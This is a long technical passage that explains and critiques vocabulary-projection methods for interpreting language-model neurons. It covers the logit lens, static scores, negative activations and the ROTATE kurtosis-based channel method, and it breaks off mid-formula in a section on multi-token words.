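# Reading Neurons Through a Model's Vocabulary: Limits Across Tokenizers and Scripts

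## How a neuron is read through the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what its parts compute. A researcher takes a vector from inside a language model, compares it with the vectors the model uses to score possible next words, and reads the best matches as a description. If the best matches for a unit are "coffee", "tea" and "soda", the researcher guesses that the unit has something to do with drinks. The technique is popular largely because it takes little computation. Its simplest form needs one matrix multiplication and no text. However, every description is drawn from a fixed list of text fragments that the model's builders chose before training, so a concept missing from the list can appear only through other fragments.

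### From text to scores

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers per token, and the model turns a token into a vector by looking up its row. In the largest GPT-2, that vector has 1,600 numbers.

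The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an output and adds it to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, say this additive structure is what lets researchers break a prediction into contributions from individual parts.

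After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number called the gain, and adds a learned bias. A common alternative, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean. The unembedding matrix, like the embedding matrix, has one row per token, and the dot product of the normalized vector with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some models use the same weights for the embedding and unembedding matrices (tied embeddings).

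### What a neuron adds

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave the description of the MLP block that most later work relies on. The block is a collection of neurons, 4,096 per layer in the model studied. Each neuron has an input vector, which the paper calls a key, and an output vector, which it calls a value. The neuron's activation is a single number, computed by taking the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream and applying a simple nonlinear function. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and outputs the sum. The output vectors are fixed after training, so only the activations depend on the text.

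Most current models complicate this a little. Shazeer proposed gated versions of the block in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the variant called SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an "in" vector, and one output vector. With x for the normalized residual stream, its activation is

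a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. So the gate vector mostly determines whether the neuron fires, while the "in" vector supplies the size and the sign. Because the sign can be negative, a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. A neuron with ReLU, the older function that sets every negative number to zero, can only add it.

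### The projection formula

Write x for the final residual-stream vector, u_t for the unembedding row of token t, Γ for the gain (as a diagonal matrix) and r for the scale by which the normalization divides. Leaving aside the bias and the subtraction of the mean, which do not affect the argument, the logit of token t is

logit_t = (x · Γu_t) / r

Since x is a sum, the logit is a sum too. A neuron with activation a and output vector w added a·w to x, so its share of the logit is

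a (w · Γu_t) / r

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the same expression, except that it subtracts an average row from every u_t, which shifts all of a neuron's scores equally. At a given position, a and r are the same for every token, so as long as a is positive, they don't affect how the neuron ranks the vocabulary. The ranking depends only on w · Γu_t, which involves weights alone. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls this weight-only factor the static score and the activation the dynamic coefficient. A neuron's top-token list consists of the tokens with the highest static scores, in descending order.

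This describes the neuron's effect on the output only if we ignore the later layers and hold r fixed. Either assumption can fail, as the experiments below show.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens. The output vector is w = (1, 0.2), the gain and r are both one, and the three tokens start out equally likely, at 33% each.

| Token | Unembedding row | Score w · u | Probability after a = +1 | Probability after a = −1 |
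|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 48% | 14% |
| cat | (1.8, 0.4) | 1.88 | 42% | 16% |
| run | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 10% | 70% |

With a positive activation, this looks like an animal neuron, but "run" drops from 33% to 10% even though its score is positive. A token's probability rises only when its score exceeds a weighted average of all the scores, so the ranking of the scores is much more informative than the sign of a single score. Geva and colleagues' 2022 derivation implies that any positive score raises a token's probability because it treats the softmax denominator as constant, but the denominator changes too.

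The gain matters too. Changing it to (0.5, 3) reverses the order, with scores of 1.0 for "dog", 1.14 for "cat" and 1.2 for "run". *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), like many other papers, writes the projection as w times the unembedding matrix, without the gain. That is fine if the gain has already been multiplied into the matrix, a common preprocessing step, but it may be misleading otherwise.

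### Negative activations

When the activation is negative, as in the last column of the table, the ranking reverses and the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. "Run", the worst match for this neuron, ends up at 70%.

This is ordinary behavior in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B that predicts the word "when" only if its activation is negative. In those contexts, the neuron suppresses the words at the head of its ranking. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the "in" vector and the output vector reverses a neuron's ranking without changing its behavior. So the "top" of a gated neuron's list can't be determined from the output vector's weights alone, without knowing whether its activation is positive or negative.

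Oskin examined twelve models built by other people, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that in the gated ones nearly half of the components carrying a prediction have negative activations. The habit of looking only at large positive activations seems to be left over from ReLU. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) makes that case for smooth activation functions, which let some negative values through. In its experiments, zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons sharply damaged the models' grammar.

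### Where the formula misses the neuron's effect

Ignoring the later layers means assuming that what a neuron writes stays in the residual stream unchanged until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a counterexample in a four-layer model. It involves a first-layer attention head rather than a neuron, but the formula works the same way with the head's output in place of a·w. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write roughly the negative of that output, and together they remove about 91% of it. The formula doesn't account for this removal, and for the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it showed the first-layer head favoring "bottom" over "top". The result stayed the same when the researchers fed that head unrelated text instead, so the head could hardly have been computing the answer from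 the prompt.

That result comes from one head in one small model, but Oskin's measurements suggest a more general pattern with depth. In a twelve-layer GPT-2-type model, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the time the model computes its logits, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Projection should therefore be most reliable for late neurons.

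Later components can also counteract a neuron's output without erasing it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. They found 68 later directions whose contribution varies in proportion to the signal from a few key neurons upstream, and 52 of those work against that signal. Ignoring later components can also understate a neuron's importance, since a neuron may matter mostly because later layers use its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) separates a component's direct effect on the logits from its full effect, which includes everything later components do with its output. Vocabulary projection addresses only the direct effect.

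Holding r fixed is a different kind of approximation. r depends on the whole residual-stream vector, so each component added to the vector also changes r. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted a head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalization and compared the change in the logit with the fixed-r formula's prediction. The formula was off by 49% of the average true effect. The error vanished in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalization.

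Changes in r generally matter less for single neurons than for whole heads, perhaps because a head usually writes a much bigger vector. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared neurons' effects with r free and with r fixed, and saw no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. But a handful of "entropy neurons" have large output vectors pointing in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their static scores are nearly flat, so a top-token list for one of them is close to noise. These neurons work by increasing r, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident while barely changing which token is most likely.

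### Projecting weights and projecting states

Researchers use the same matrix for two different jobs, and it's easy to confuse them.

One use of the vocabulary is to read a model's intermediate state during a run. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method as the "logit lens" in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The method takes GPT-2's residual-stream vector after an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a provisional guess at the next token. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the guesses improved with depth. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive".

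The other use of this method is to read the weights themselves, without any input. In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output matrix. They noted that the resulting probabilities are uncalibrated because the activation is missing, but that the ranking of tokens stays the same. Their model used ReLU, which rules out the negative activations that would reverse the ranking. The split into static score and dynamic coefficient comes from their 2022 paper, which also reported that the top tokens of many output vectors share a recognizable concept.

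A state belongs to one position in one text and sums up everything the model has written there so far, so its projection indicates what might come next at that position. An output vector belongs to the model as a whole, and its projection indicates which tokens the neuron would push toward if it fired, but not when it fires. Oskin estimates that what a component writes depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires, and that the output vector alone narrows the answer only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Success in reading one is also weak evidence of success in reading the other, since a sum of thousands of vectors can give a sensible next-token guess even if most of those vectors, read alone, do not.

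Direct logit attribution lies between the two. It uses the full formula with the actual activation filled in, so it requires running the model. It measures how much one component contributed to one prediction, with the same caveats about r and later layers.

### What a top-token list takes for granted

Reading a top-token list as a description of a vector assumes that the vector lies in the output matrix's coordinates, that the relevant concept has its own token, and that the model uses what the list shows.

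Geva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their conversion assumes "(naïvely)" that all layers operate in the same embedding space. The logit-lens post explains why this assumption could fail. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the lens would produce gibberish. The post's guess is that training discourages this because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and because a penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect rough agreement between layers, but they don't guarantee it. The method also gives no warning when the coordinates are wrong, because it still produces a ranked list of tokens. Oskin ran into this problem when checking whether mid-layer components that write a signal match the ones that read it. Scoring the writers through the unembedding matrix and the readers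 in their own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates gave +0.28. Fitted lenses, which learn a correction from a body of text, are one response to the problem.

The assumption about tokens is easier to overlook. The unembedding matrix has rows only for vocabulary entries. GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive", so the matrix has a row for each piece but none for the whole word. If the toy neuron were really about wolves, its list would still begin with "dog" and "cat", because those are the nearest rows available, and the numbers would not show that they were substitutes. Oskin's figures for the input side suggest that such cases are common, since roughly three quarters of what drives a neuron has no name in the vocabulary.

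Finally, a readable token list does not show that a neuron affects the model's output. Ahmad and colleagues collected neurons and other directions whose highest- or lowest-ranked tokens included a word for truth or falsity, in English or another language. They then intervened on each one to test whether it affected the model's true-or-false verdict. In each of the four models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. Others with equally readable token lists had no effect, and some pushed the model away from the correct verdict.

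## What a neuron's top tokens reveal and miss

### Reading output vectors by hand

The best early case for reading neurons through the vocabulary came in 2022, when Geva and colleagues had people read output vectors from every layer of two models. One was WikiLM, which had 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The other was a 12-layer GPT-2, whose vocabulary mixes words with pieces of words. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, an earlier paper by Geva and other colleagues, had found recognizable patterns in upper layers.

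The researchers picked ten output vectors at random from each layer, 280 in all. Graduate students in natural language processing looked at each vector's top 30 tokens and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them, such as past-tense verbs or mammals. Marking a vector took 8.5 minutes on average. As a control, the researchers repeated the exercise with random vectors that had the same mean and spread as the real ones.

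| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a concept, real vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Concepts per real vector | 1.5 | 1.1 |

These are percentages of tokens, so they don't mean that 37% of GPT-2's neurons are readable. The control matters because people who look for patterns in 30 words will usually find some. The patterns in the random vectors were poorer, though. In WikiLM, they were all lists of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 4% of the random vectors' tokens fit a semantic pattern, compared with 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens.

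The comparison can't show whether WikiLM's higher score comes from its whole-word vocabulary, because the WikiLM readers also had dictionary definitions beside each word and an extra category for names. Still, Geva and colleagues found that word fragments made the task harder, and they warned that the method's success might depend on the tokenizer.

Single neurons were easier to read than whole MLP blocks. When the researchers projected a block's full output and excluded patterns of punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2 fit a concept. Normalizing GPT-2's output vectors before projection changed about six or seven tokens in a list of 30, an overlap of 64.5% (intersection over union).

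An intervention provided more persuasive evidence. If the lists describe what neurons promote, switching on neurons whose lists contain polite words should make a model's text more polite. Geva and colleagues searched the lists of a 24-layer GPT-2 for words like "safe" and "thank", chose ten neurons in under five minutes, and held their activations at 3 while the model wrote. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. The intervention also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

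Another test forced ten neurons whose lists an automatic toxicity scorer had rated harmless, and this reduced toxic continuations only to 52.7%. So forcing ten neurons with inoffensive lists isn't enough, and a person's judgment of what the lists were about was informative. However, all ten hand-picked neurons were in the second half of the network, where projection works best. The experiment also held the neurons at a high positive value, so it reveals little about when they activate on their own, or with which sign.

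Findings by Geva and colleagues support reading the top of a neuron's token list rather than the bottom. They examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score that any of these neurons gave it averaged 8.5 in GPT-2. For a token that lost first place, the highest score averaged 4.0, and the average score was close to zero. Tokens mostly lost their lead because others overtook them, not because neurons pushed them down. This pattern did not hold in the last few layers, where some neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score. Some of the largest outputs in GPT-2 also came from neurons with negative activations, which promote the tokens at the bottom of their lists.

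### Adding the inputs

A neuron's top tokens don't show what makes it fire. The usual way to find out is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and have a language model summarize them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with vocabulary projection and then combined the two.

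The researchers worked with 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and with thousands of directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For projection, they had a language model write a description based on the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens.

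The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers set the neuron's activation to high values while the model wrote, did the same with two other neurons, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, a choice that random guessing would get right 33% of the time.

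| Basis of the description (Llama neurons) | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top and bottom tokens | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Both | 86.7% | 40.7% |

Activating passages are good for identifying what triggers a neuron but nearly useless for describing its effect on the model's output. Token lists describe that effect better, but they score only 45.8%, compared with 33% for guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combined descriptions do best overall. That is right for the sparse-autoencoder directions but less clear for the neurons, where adding the passages to the token lists lowered the output score. Even their best combination, which also used a third method, reached only 44.6%.

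Combining the two sources can still reveal something that neither contains. One direction activated on text about business and competition, while its output promoted the concept of war. Together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 directions, counting only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions matched in 41% of cases, and in 23% the token list gave a more general version of the same idea. In another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

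Token lists can also help find activating inputs that a text collection misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 directions with no known activating text and built prompts from each direction's top and bottom tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the directions from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP outputs. In most successful cases, a single listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the direction.

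### Several concepts in one vector

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to and promote several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts' representations overlap and each neuron helps represent several.

A single ranked list handles this badly, and simple arithmetic is enough to see why. Suppose an output vector is the sum of three concept directions:

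w = 0.8c₁ + 0.5c₂ + 0.3c₃

Suppose also that each concept's tokens score 1 on that concept's direction and 0 on the other two. Tokens for c₁ then score 0.8, tokens for c₂ score 0.5, and tokens for c₃ score 0.3. If c₁ has 50 tokens, which is easy to reach once we count plurals, capitalized forms and versions with a leading space, they fill the top 50. The list looks coherent but omits two of the neuron's three concepts.

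A large vocabulary makes this worse. Gemma-2, an open model family from Google, has 256,000 tokens. If the scores of unrelated tokens followed a bell curve, about 5,800 of them would land more than two standard deviations above the mean by chance. If the tokens for a real but weak concept scored at that level, they would rank thousands of places down, and someone reading only the top tokens would miss them.

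One way around the problem is to group the texts that activate a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks these texts into segments of meaning, turns each segment into a vector and clusters the vectors. For neuron 2941 in layer 5 of a Llama model, the segments form visibly separate groups. This is a single illustrative neuron, and the approach needs the large text collection that vocabulary projection was meant to avoid.

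It is also not entirely clear what should count as several concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that two sentences can activate the same neurons just because they share a word. Its experiments measure the effect of word form by comparing sentences that use one word in two senses, and the effect of meaning by comparing sentences that use different words in the same sense, looking in each case at the overlap in their active neurons. A top-token list can't separate these effects, because the token "bank" has one row in the unembedding matrix whether the text is about money or a river.

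### Splitting a neuron by kurtosis

In 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues proposed ROTATE, a method for separating a neuron's concepts using the weights alone. It searches for directions close to the neuron's vector that each give a few tokens extremely high or low scores and leave the rest of the vocabulary near the average.

The measure of this property is vocabulary kurtosis. With z_t for the score of token t, μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and V for the size of the vocabulary, it is

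K = (1/V) Σ ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. Kurtosis raises each token's distance from the mean to the fourth power, so a token ten standard deviations away counts 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away, and a handful of extreme tokens can determine the result.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already applied kurtosis to neurons, together with skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. Neurons that promote a small set of related tokens, such as years, have high kurtosis and positive skew. Neurons that suppress such a set, for example tokens containing an open parenthesis, also have high kurtosis, but their skew is negative.

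Avrahamy and colleagues added the idea that high kurtosis indicates a single concept. They compared neurons that an earlier study had identified as carrying one concept each with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This evidence is a little circular, since those neurons were already known for their coherent token lists. More independent support comes from the training of OLMo-2-7B, where kurtosis starts near zero, rises sharply early on and ends up highest in the middle and final layers. Training therefore produces the structure, though it is still unclear what the structure means.

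To find one direction v for a neuron with weight vector w, ROTATE minimizes

L = −λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The remaining terms penalize moving away from w, because without them the search could end at a token-aligned direction unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The method doesn't adjust v freely. It learns a vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to it:

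v = w − 2 ((w · h)/(h · h)) h

This is a reflection, so v has the same length as w and only its direction changes. (One reflection isn't a rotation, but using two, which gives a rotation, made almost no difference.) The search starts from a random h and improves it by gradient descent for up to 3,000 steps.

The search tends to find the same direction even when run repeatedly from different starting points, so ROTATE masks tokens it has already found. After each search, it excludes from later kurtosis calculations every token whose score lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, then restarts from the original w. Avrahamy and colleagues repeat this 50 times per weight vector and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. ROTATE also excludes known under-trained tokens from the start, since their unusual vectors would otherwise attract the search.

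The masking is essential because without it, the channels found over 20 rounds together accounted for 19% of the length of the original vector, compared with 78% with it. The channels were also fairly stable. Across four runs from different random starts on 50 neurons, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The method takes far more compute than a plain projection, at about 3.8 hours on one high-end GPU for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, but it needs no text.

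### How well the channels describe the neuron

The search for channels uses no data, but the descriptions that the researchers tested were based partly on text. Avrahamy and colleagues ran the model over two million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded what activated each neuron. A language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and activating passages.

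They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the input side, they split the gate vector and scored the channels in two ways.

Faithfulness is the share of channels whose description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones, and the channel passes if the fitting sentences activate the neuron significantly more. Completeness measures how well the channels cover the neuron's behavior. The researchers take texts that strongly activate the neuron, match each to the channel that best aligns with it, and have a judge model pick that channel's description from five options, so guessing would score 20%.

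| Method (Gemma-2-2B, layers 4 and 18) | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.46–0.47 | 55–60% |
| Sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.33–0.37 | 36–49% |
| Random channels | 0.17–0.24 | 20% |
| Raw top 50 tokens, taken repeatedly | 0.10 | 4% |

In Llama, ROTATE did better on faithfulness, at 0.58 to 0.71, and about the same on completeness, at 49% to 55%.

The baseline in the last row of the table projects the vector, treats the top 50 tokens as one channel, masks them, and repeats with the next 50. It was tested on 20 neurons and did worse than random channels. This is probably partly because blocks of 50 group tokens by score, not meaning, as the three-concept example suggests. But its completeness of 4% is strange, because random guessing would give 20%. The judge must have been systematically avoiding the right answer, and the paper doesn't explain why. The result is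 good evidence against splitting a raw ranking into blocks, but weaker evidence about the first 50 tokens, which are the ones people read.

The faithfulness test is also more lenient than it looks. Random channels passed it about a fifth of the time, although only 5% should pass at its significance threshold if descriptions made no difference to activation. The instructions for writing the test sentences also asked for words from the description, so a neuron that responds to the word "ride" would pass even if it had nothing to do with the idea of riding.

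Avrahamy and colleagues also checked whether the channels reorder the neuron's own top tokens. For 20 gate vectors, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the raw projection. Of these tokens, 97.1% were outside the raw top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

A median rank near the halfway point is roughly what tokens picked at random would give, though Avrahamy and colleagues take it to mean that the channels bring out tokens that direct projection never reaches. A channel is w plus a multiple of h, and the search chooses h to raise kurtosis, so some of a channel's match with its tokens must come from the added part. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether the concept was in the neuron or came in with h. Settling that requires evidence of how the neuron behaves, so the faithfulness scores and the ablations are the most important evidence.

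### What happens when a channel is removed

On the input side, the researchers assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating examples to the channel that aligned best with it. They then removed one channel from the gate vector and remeasured the activations. Examples assigned to the removed channel lost nearly all their activation, while the others kept nearly all of theirs.

The first half of that result is partly built in. Removing a channel v, scaled to length one, changes the gate vector's dot product with an input x from w · x to

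w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

Removing v was bound to hurt the examples assigned to it the most, since those are the ones where v · x is especially large. It is more informative that the other examples barely changed, because if the channels had been slight variations on one direction, removing any of them would have damaged all the examples.

The output side needs a different test, because a neuron writes its whole output vector every time it fires. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an internal vector into a prompt in place of a token and has the model generate text from it. Their prompt repeated a few items ("cat" followed by "cat", and so on) and ended with the neuron's output vector. They measured the share of generated tokens that were among a given channel's top 50. Removing that channel cut the share by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same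 neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average, though with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points.

So the output channels separate, at least when the model reads the vector in isolation. But the test conditions were far from normal. Output vectors are much shorter than token embeddings, so the researchers multiplied them by factors of up to 400. They also inserted them before the first layer, even though a neuron in layer 18 writes much later in the model. The test shows that the model can decode the channel's tokens from the vector, but not whether the neuron promotes those tokens in ordinary text.

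The last experiment compared full neuron descriptions. For 150 Llama neurons, a judge model saw an activating passage and chose between a description built from ROTATE channels and one built by another method. ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong method based on activating passages, on moderately activating text from the Pile. ROTATE roughly tied with descriptions that combined activating passages with raw top tokens on the most strongly activating text, and did better than them on other text.

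The judging rules probably helped ROTATE, whose descriptions tend to list many themes. Under these rules, the judge had to favor a description if any one of its themes fit the passage, and could not count extra themes against it. For one neuron in layer 22, both descriptions were mainly about sleep, and the passage was C++ code about host names. ROTATE won, apparently because its description also mentioned code that filters arrays. The neuron may respond to both sleep and code, but a long enough list of themes will fit almost any passage.

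### One neuron with two vocabularies

Neuron 9005, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, shows what the channels can add when they work. Its activation is positive on technical text about negation and signs, such as code full of comparisons and minus signs (+2.76 in one example). Its activation is negative on sentences about delay, such as "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city..." (−4.53).

Both kinds of text seem to open the gate because the gate vector has an input channel for "negative" and another for "until". The "in" vector then determines the sign, as its dot product with the residual stream is +1.76 for the code and −2.25 for the sentence about 1817.

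The output vector has channels for both cases:

| When the neuron fires | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|
| Positively | "negative", "positive"; closing brackets in code; dashes |
| Negatively | "wasn't", "weren't", "didn't"; "until", "Till", "hasta", "jusqu"; "wait", "waiting", "waited" |

The channels in the bottom row have negative skew, which means their extreme tokens have low scores and a negative activation promotes them. Anyone who read only the top of the output vector's ranking would be looking at the wrong end of it in the example where the neuron fires hardest.

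One of these channels is multilingual. "Hasta" is Spanish for "until", and "jusqu" is a fragment of the French "jusqu'à". The neuron therefore seems to promote a concept across languages, not just an English word.

Even when a neuron's top tokens share a single concept, they don't show whether the neuron adds or subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that some neurons write roughly what they detect, which strengthens it, while others write roughly the opposite, which removes it. A neuron that writes the opposite can have "review" at the top of its output list and still subtract "review" when the model is already tending to predict that word and the gate is open.

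Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect, while those in later layers tend to remove it. Vocabulary projection's token scores best match a neuron's direct effect in the late layers, but that is also where we should be most careful about reading the top tokens as what the neuron promotes. Comparing a neuron's "in" and output vectors takes little compute and needs no text, so it would make sense to do it whenever someone publishes a list of top tokens.

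### How far the results reach

ROTATE's evidence comes from two models, Gemma and Llama, and mainly from layers that Avrahamy and colleagues chose for their close alignment with the vocabulary. When they tested a wider set of layers, every layer beat chance, but the layers they chose for the main results had the highest completeness scores. In Gemma, layers 4 and 18 scored 56% and 60%, while layers 2, 8 and 24 scored between 37% and 44%. In Llama, layer 18 scored 55% and layer 8 scored 36%.

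The test text is also mostly English, both in the Pile and in FineWeb, the other collection in the description experiment. A neuron's most activating examples can only come from this text, so if the neuron had a Korean channel, few of them would match it. Completeness would then hardly change if ROTATE missed that channel. The scores therefore mainly measure how well channels explain neurons on English text.

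By design, ROTATE finds only directions that stand out in the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge this and name neurons that regulate confidence or track position as examples outside its scope. A neuron can also combine a function like these with one that is visible in the vocabulary, in which case its channels might be perfectly accurate and still leave out something important. The completeness evaluation would not reveal the omission, because the judge chooses among five descriptions and has no option to say that none of them explains the activation.

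### A concept spread over many languages

Kurtosis is higher for directions that concentrate on a few tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues don't test it on a concept that has a token in each of ten languages, so what follows is a deduction from the formula.

Suppose k tokens express the concept, each with an unembedding row of length one, and a vector of length one has to favor them all equally.

If the rows are all perpendicular, the vector can give each token a score of at most 1/√k. The fourth powers of those scores add up to k × 1/k², or 1/k, so ten translations contribute a tenth as much to kurtosis as a single token would. If the rows all point in the same direction, the vector scores 1 on every token and the fourth powers add up to k, so ten translations contribute about ten times as much as one.

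Real models are presumably somewhere in between, and how similar the rows for translations are may vary by concept and language. Where the rows are similar, ROTATE should find multilingual channels like the one in neuron 9005. Where they aren't, it should tend to find single-language channels, returning "until" and "hasta" separately or finding only one of them. A researcher might then conclude that the neuron is specific to English when its concept is actually shared by many languages.

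Low kurtosis is just as ambiguous. Avrahamy and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a vector mixes several concepts, but a vector that spreads one concept thinly over many languages would have similarly low kurtosis. These interpretations also assume that each language has a token for the concept. If the tokenizer splits a word, that word can raise a direction's kurtosis only through its fragments.

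## Words and names that span several tokens

Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens that doesn't include "patrolling", so the tokenizer splits the word into "pat" and "rolling". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how little a word's pieces can have to do with its meaning. As with GPT-2 and "autoregressive", the unembedding matrix has rows only for the pieces, so "patrolling" can't appear in any top-token list.

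Suppose a neuron helps the model write "patrolling". Because the model writes one token at a time, the neuron can at most make "pat" more likely before the word begins. But "pat" is also a word itself and the start of any other word the tokenizer splits there, so someone who sees it at the top of the neuron's list can't tell which of these the neuron promotes. Another neuron might fire on "pat" and promote "rolling", and a reader of its list might think of dice or hills. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports late-layer neurons that seem to work like this.

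Token boundaries often have no relation to meaning. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, so capitalization can change which fragments represent a concept.

Adding up the rows of the pieces is an obvious fix, but it loses their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "hole black" get the same sum. They also took 500 words that have their own token, such as "airport", cut each word in two, and averaged the two pieces' directions. The average was closest to the original word's direction in only 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

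### How a model puts a word back together

Models handle split words well, so they must combine the pieces somehow, a process researchers call detokenization. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, after finding neurons in early layers that respond to whole words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of their examples, "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

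Feucht and colleagues looked for a trace of this process by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe takes the residual stream at one position and layer and predicts the token at a fixed offset, from three tokens back to one ahead. They then ran the probes on factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply. The same pattern appeared at the last tokens of split words in Wikipedia articles, and also in Llama-3-8b.

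To turn this "erasure" into a score, Feucht and colleagues defined δ(t, i) as the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

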